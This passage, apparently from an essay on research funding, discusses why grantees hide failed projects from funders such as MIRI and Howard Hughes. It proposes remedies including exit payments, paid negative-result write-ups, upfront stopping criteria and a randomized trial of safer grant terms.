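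Secure funding can even reduce some kinds of openness. A potential donor to the 2025 fundraiser asked MIRI which projects had failed and what they had cost. The employee who answered said that MIRI doesn't publish complete lists of its work and budgets, partly because it wants to try unusual things without justifying each one. He accepted that donors who wanted to buy a specific result should give less to MIRI. An organization that depended on those donors would have had to provide more detail. Still, when asked, he named a failure that the published accounts of successes would not have revealed.

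### Practices that might help

Many funders say they tolerate failure, but they don't always mean the same thing. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to produce little or nothing and a few successes to justify the rest. Accepting failures across its portfolio doesn't commit the fund to helping a grantee whose project fails. The fund mainly supports new projects, so a group that reports a failure may have to seek its next grant from a funder that is less tolerant of failure.

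Grantees would have more reason to believe a funder that published what it did after earlier failures. If six of the last ten groups that reported a failure got money for another idea, a director could weigh that record against the risk of staying silent. In the example of a group halfway through a two-year grant, a 60% chance of a new grant plus a six-month exit payment would be enough to make candour the better choice. The funder wouldn't have to name the groups, though with only ten cases people in the field might guess which they were.

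Separating evaluation from renewal is harder in practice. At Coefficient Giving, the investigator who checks on a grant every six months normally also opens the case for renewing it, so a grantee will treat each check-in as part of the next application. A funder could have someone else do the check-ins and keep the reports confidential, but then the people who decide on renewal might fund another two years of work in a direction that their colleague knew had failed. The survey evidence that grantees are less positive after a change of contact is another reason to be cautious about splitting the roles.

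It would be better for the funder to decide by month 15 of a two-year grant whether to keep supporting the team, and only then hold a frank review of what the team should work on next. The researchers could then admit that a method had failed without risking their salaries, and the funder could still stop paying for that method. The funder would sometimes renew a team that it would have dropped if it had heard everything first. Howard Hughes accepts a similar risk in its first review.

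Howard Hughes also asks investigators to submit only their five best papers from the previous five years. The median investigator publishes 25 in that time and can leave out 20 without concealing anything. This removes the penalty for a failed experiment, but it doesn't help anyone learn about the failure. A funder could copy the rule for renewals and ask grantees to describe failures in a separate report that has no effect on the decision.

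Paying for write-ups of negative results would make those reports more useful. Suppose three researchers spend a month documenting a failed method, at a cost of $50,000. If each of ten other groups had a 20% chance of wasting a similar month on the same idea, the write-up would save them an average of $100,000 in total. The funder should reserve the money at the start, because a group that is running out of funds will spend its last month looking for more. If publishing the details would be dangerous, the researchers could give a private version to the funder and a few trusted groups.

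However, a $50,000 payment for writing up a failure is small compared with losing a year of funding. It mostly helps researchers who have already decided to stop, and will rarely persuade people to disclose failures they are hiding to protect their jobs. It could also lead to carefully written reports on trivial experiments, so the funder should pay for negative results only when another group could plausibly have tried the same thing.

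The easiest practice is for a funder to ask, before the grant starts, what could go wrong and what result would persuade the grantee to stop, then ask both questions again at each check-in. This gives the grantee a natural opportunity to mention a problem. It won't do much when a grantee has a strong financial reason to stay silent, but some grantees seem to stay silent without one.

A large funder could test whether safer terms make grantees more candid. It could randomly choose half of about 120 existing grantees and promise them six months of funding if they report that their direction has failed. The promise should come after the projects have begun, so that it can't influence how risky they are. The two groups' projects would then be similar, and a difference in the number of reported failures would be evidence about candour. A trial of this size would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting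 an increase from 10% to 30% in the share of grantees reporting a failure. Outside experts would need to check the reports, since some grantees might declare a failure just to get the money.
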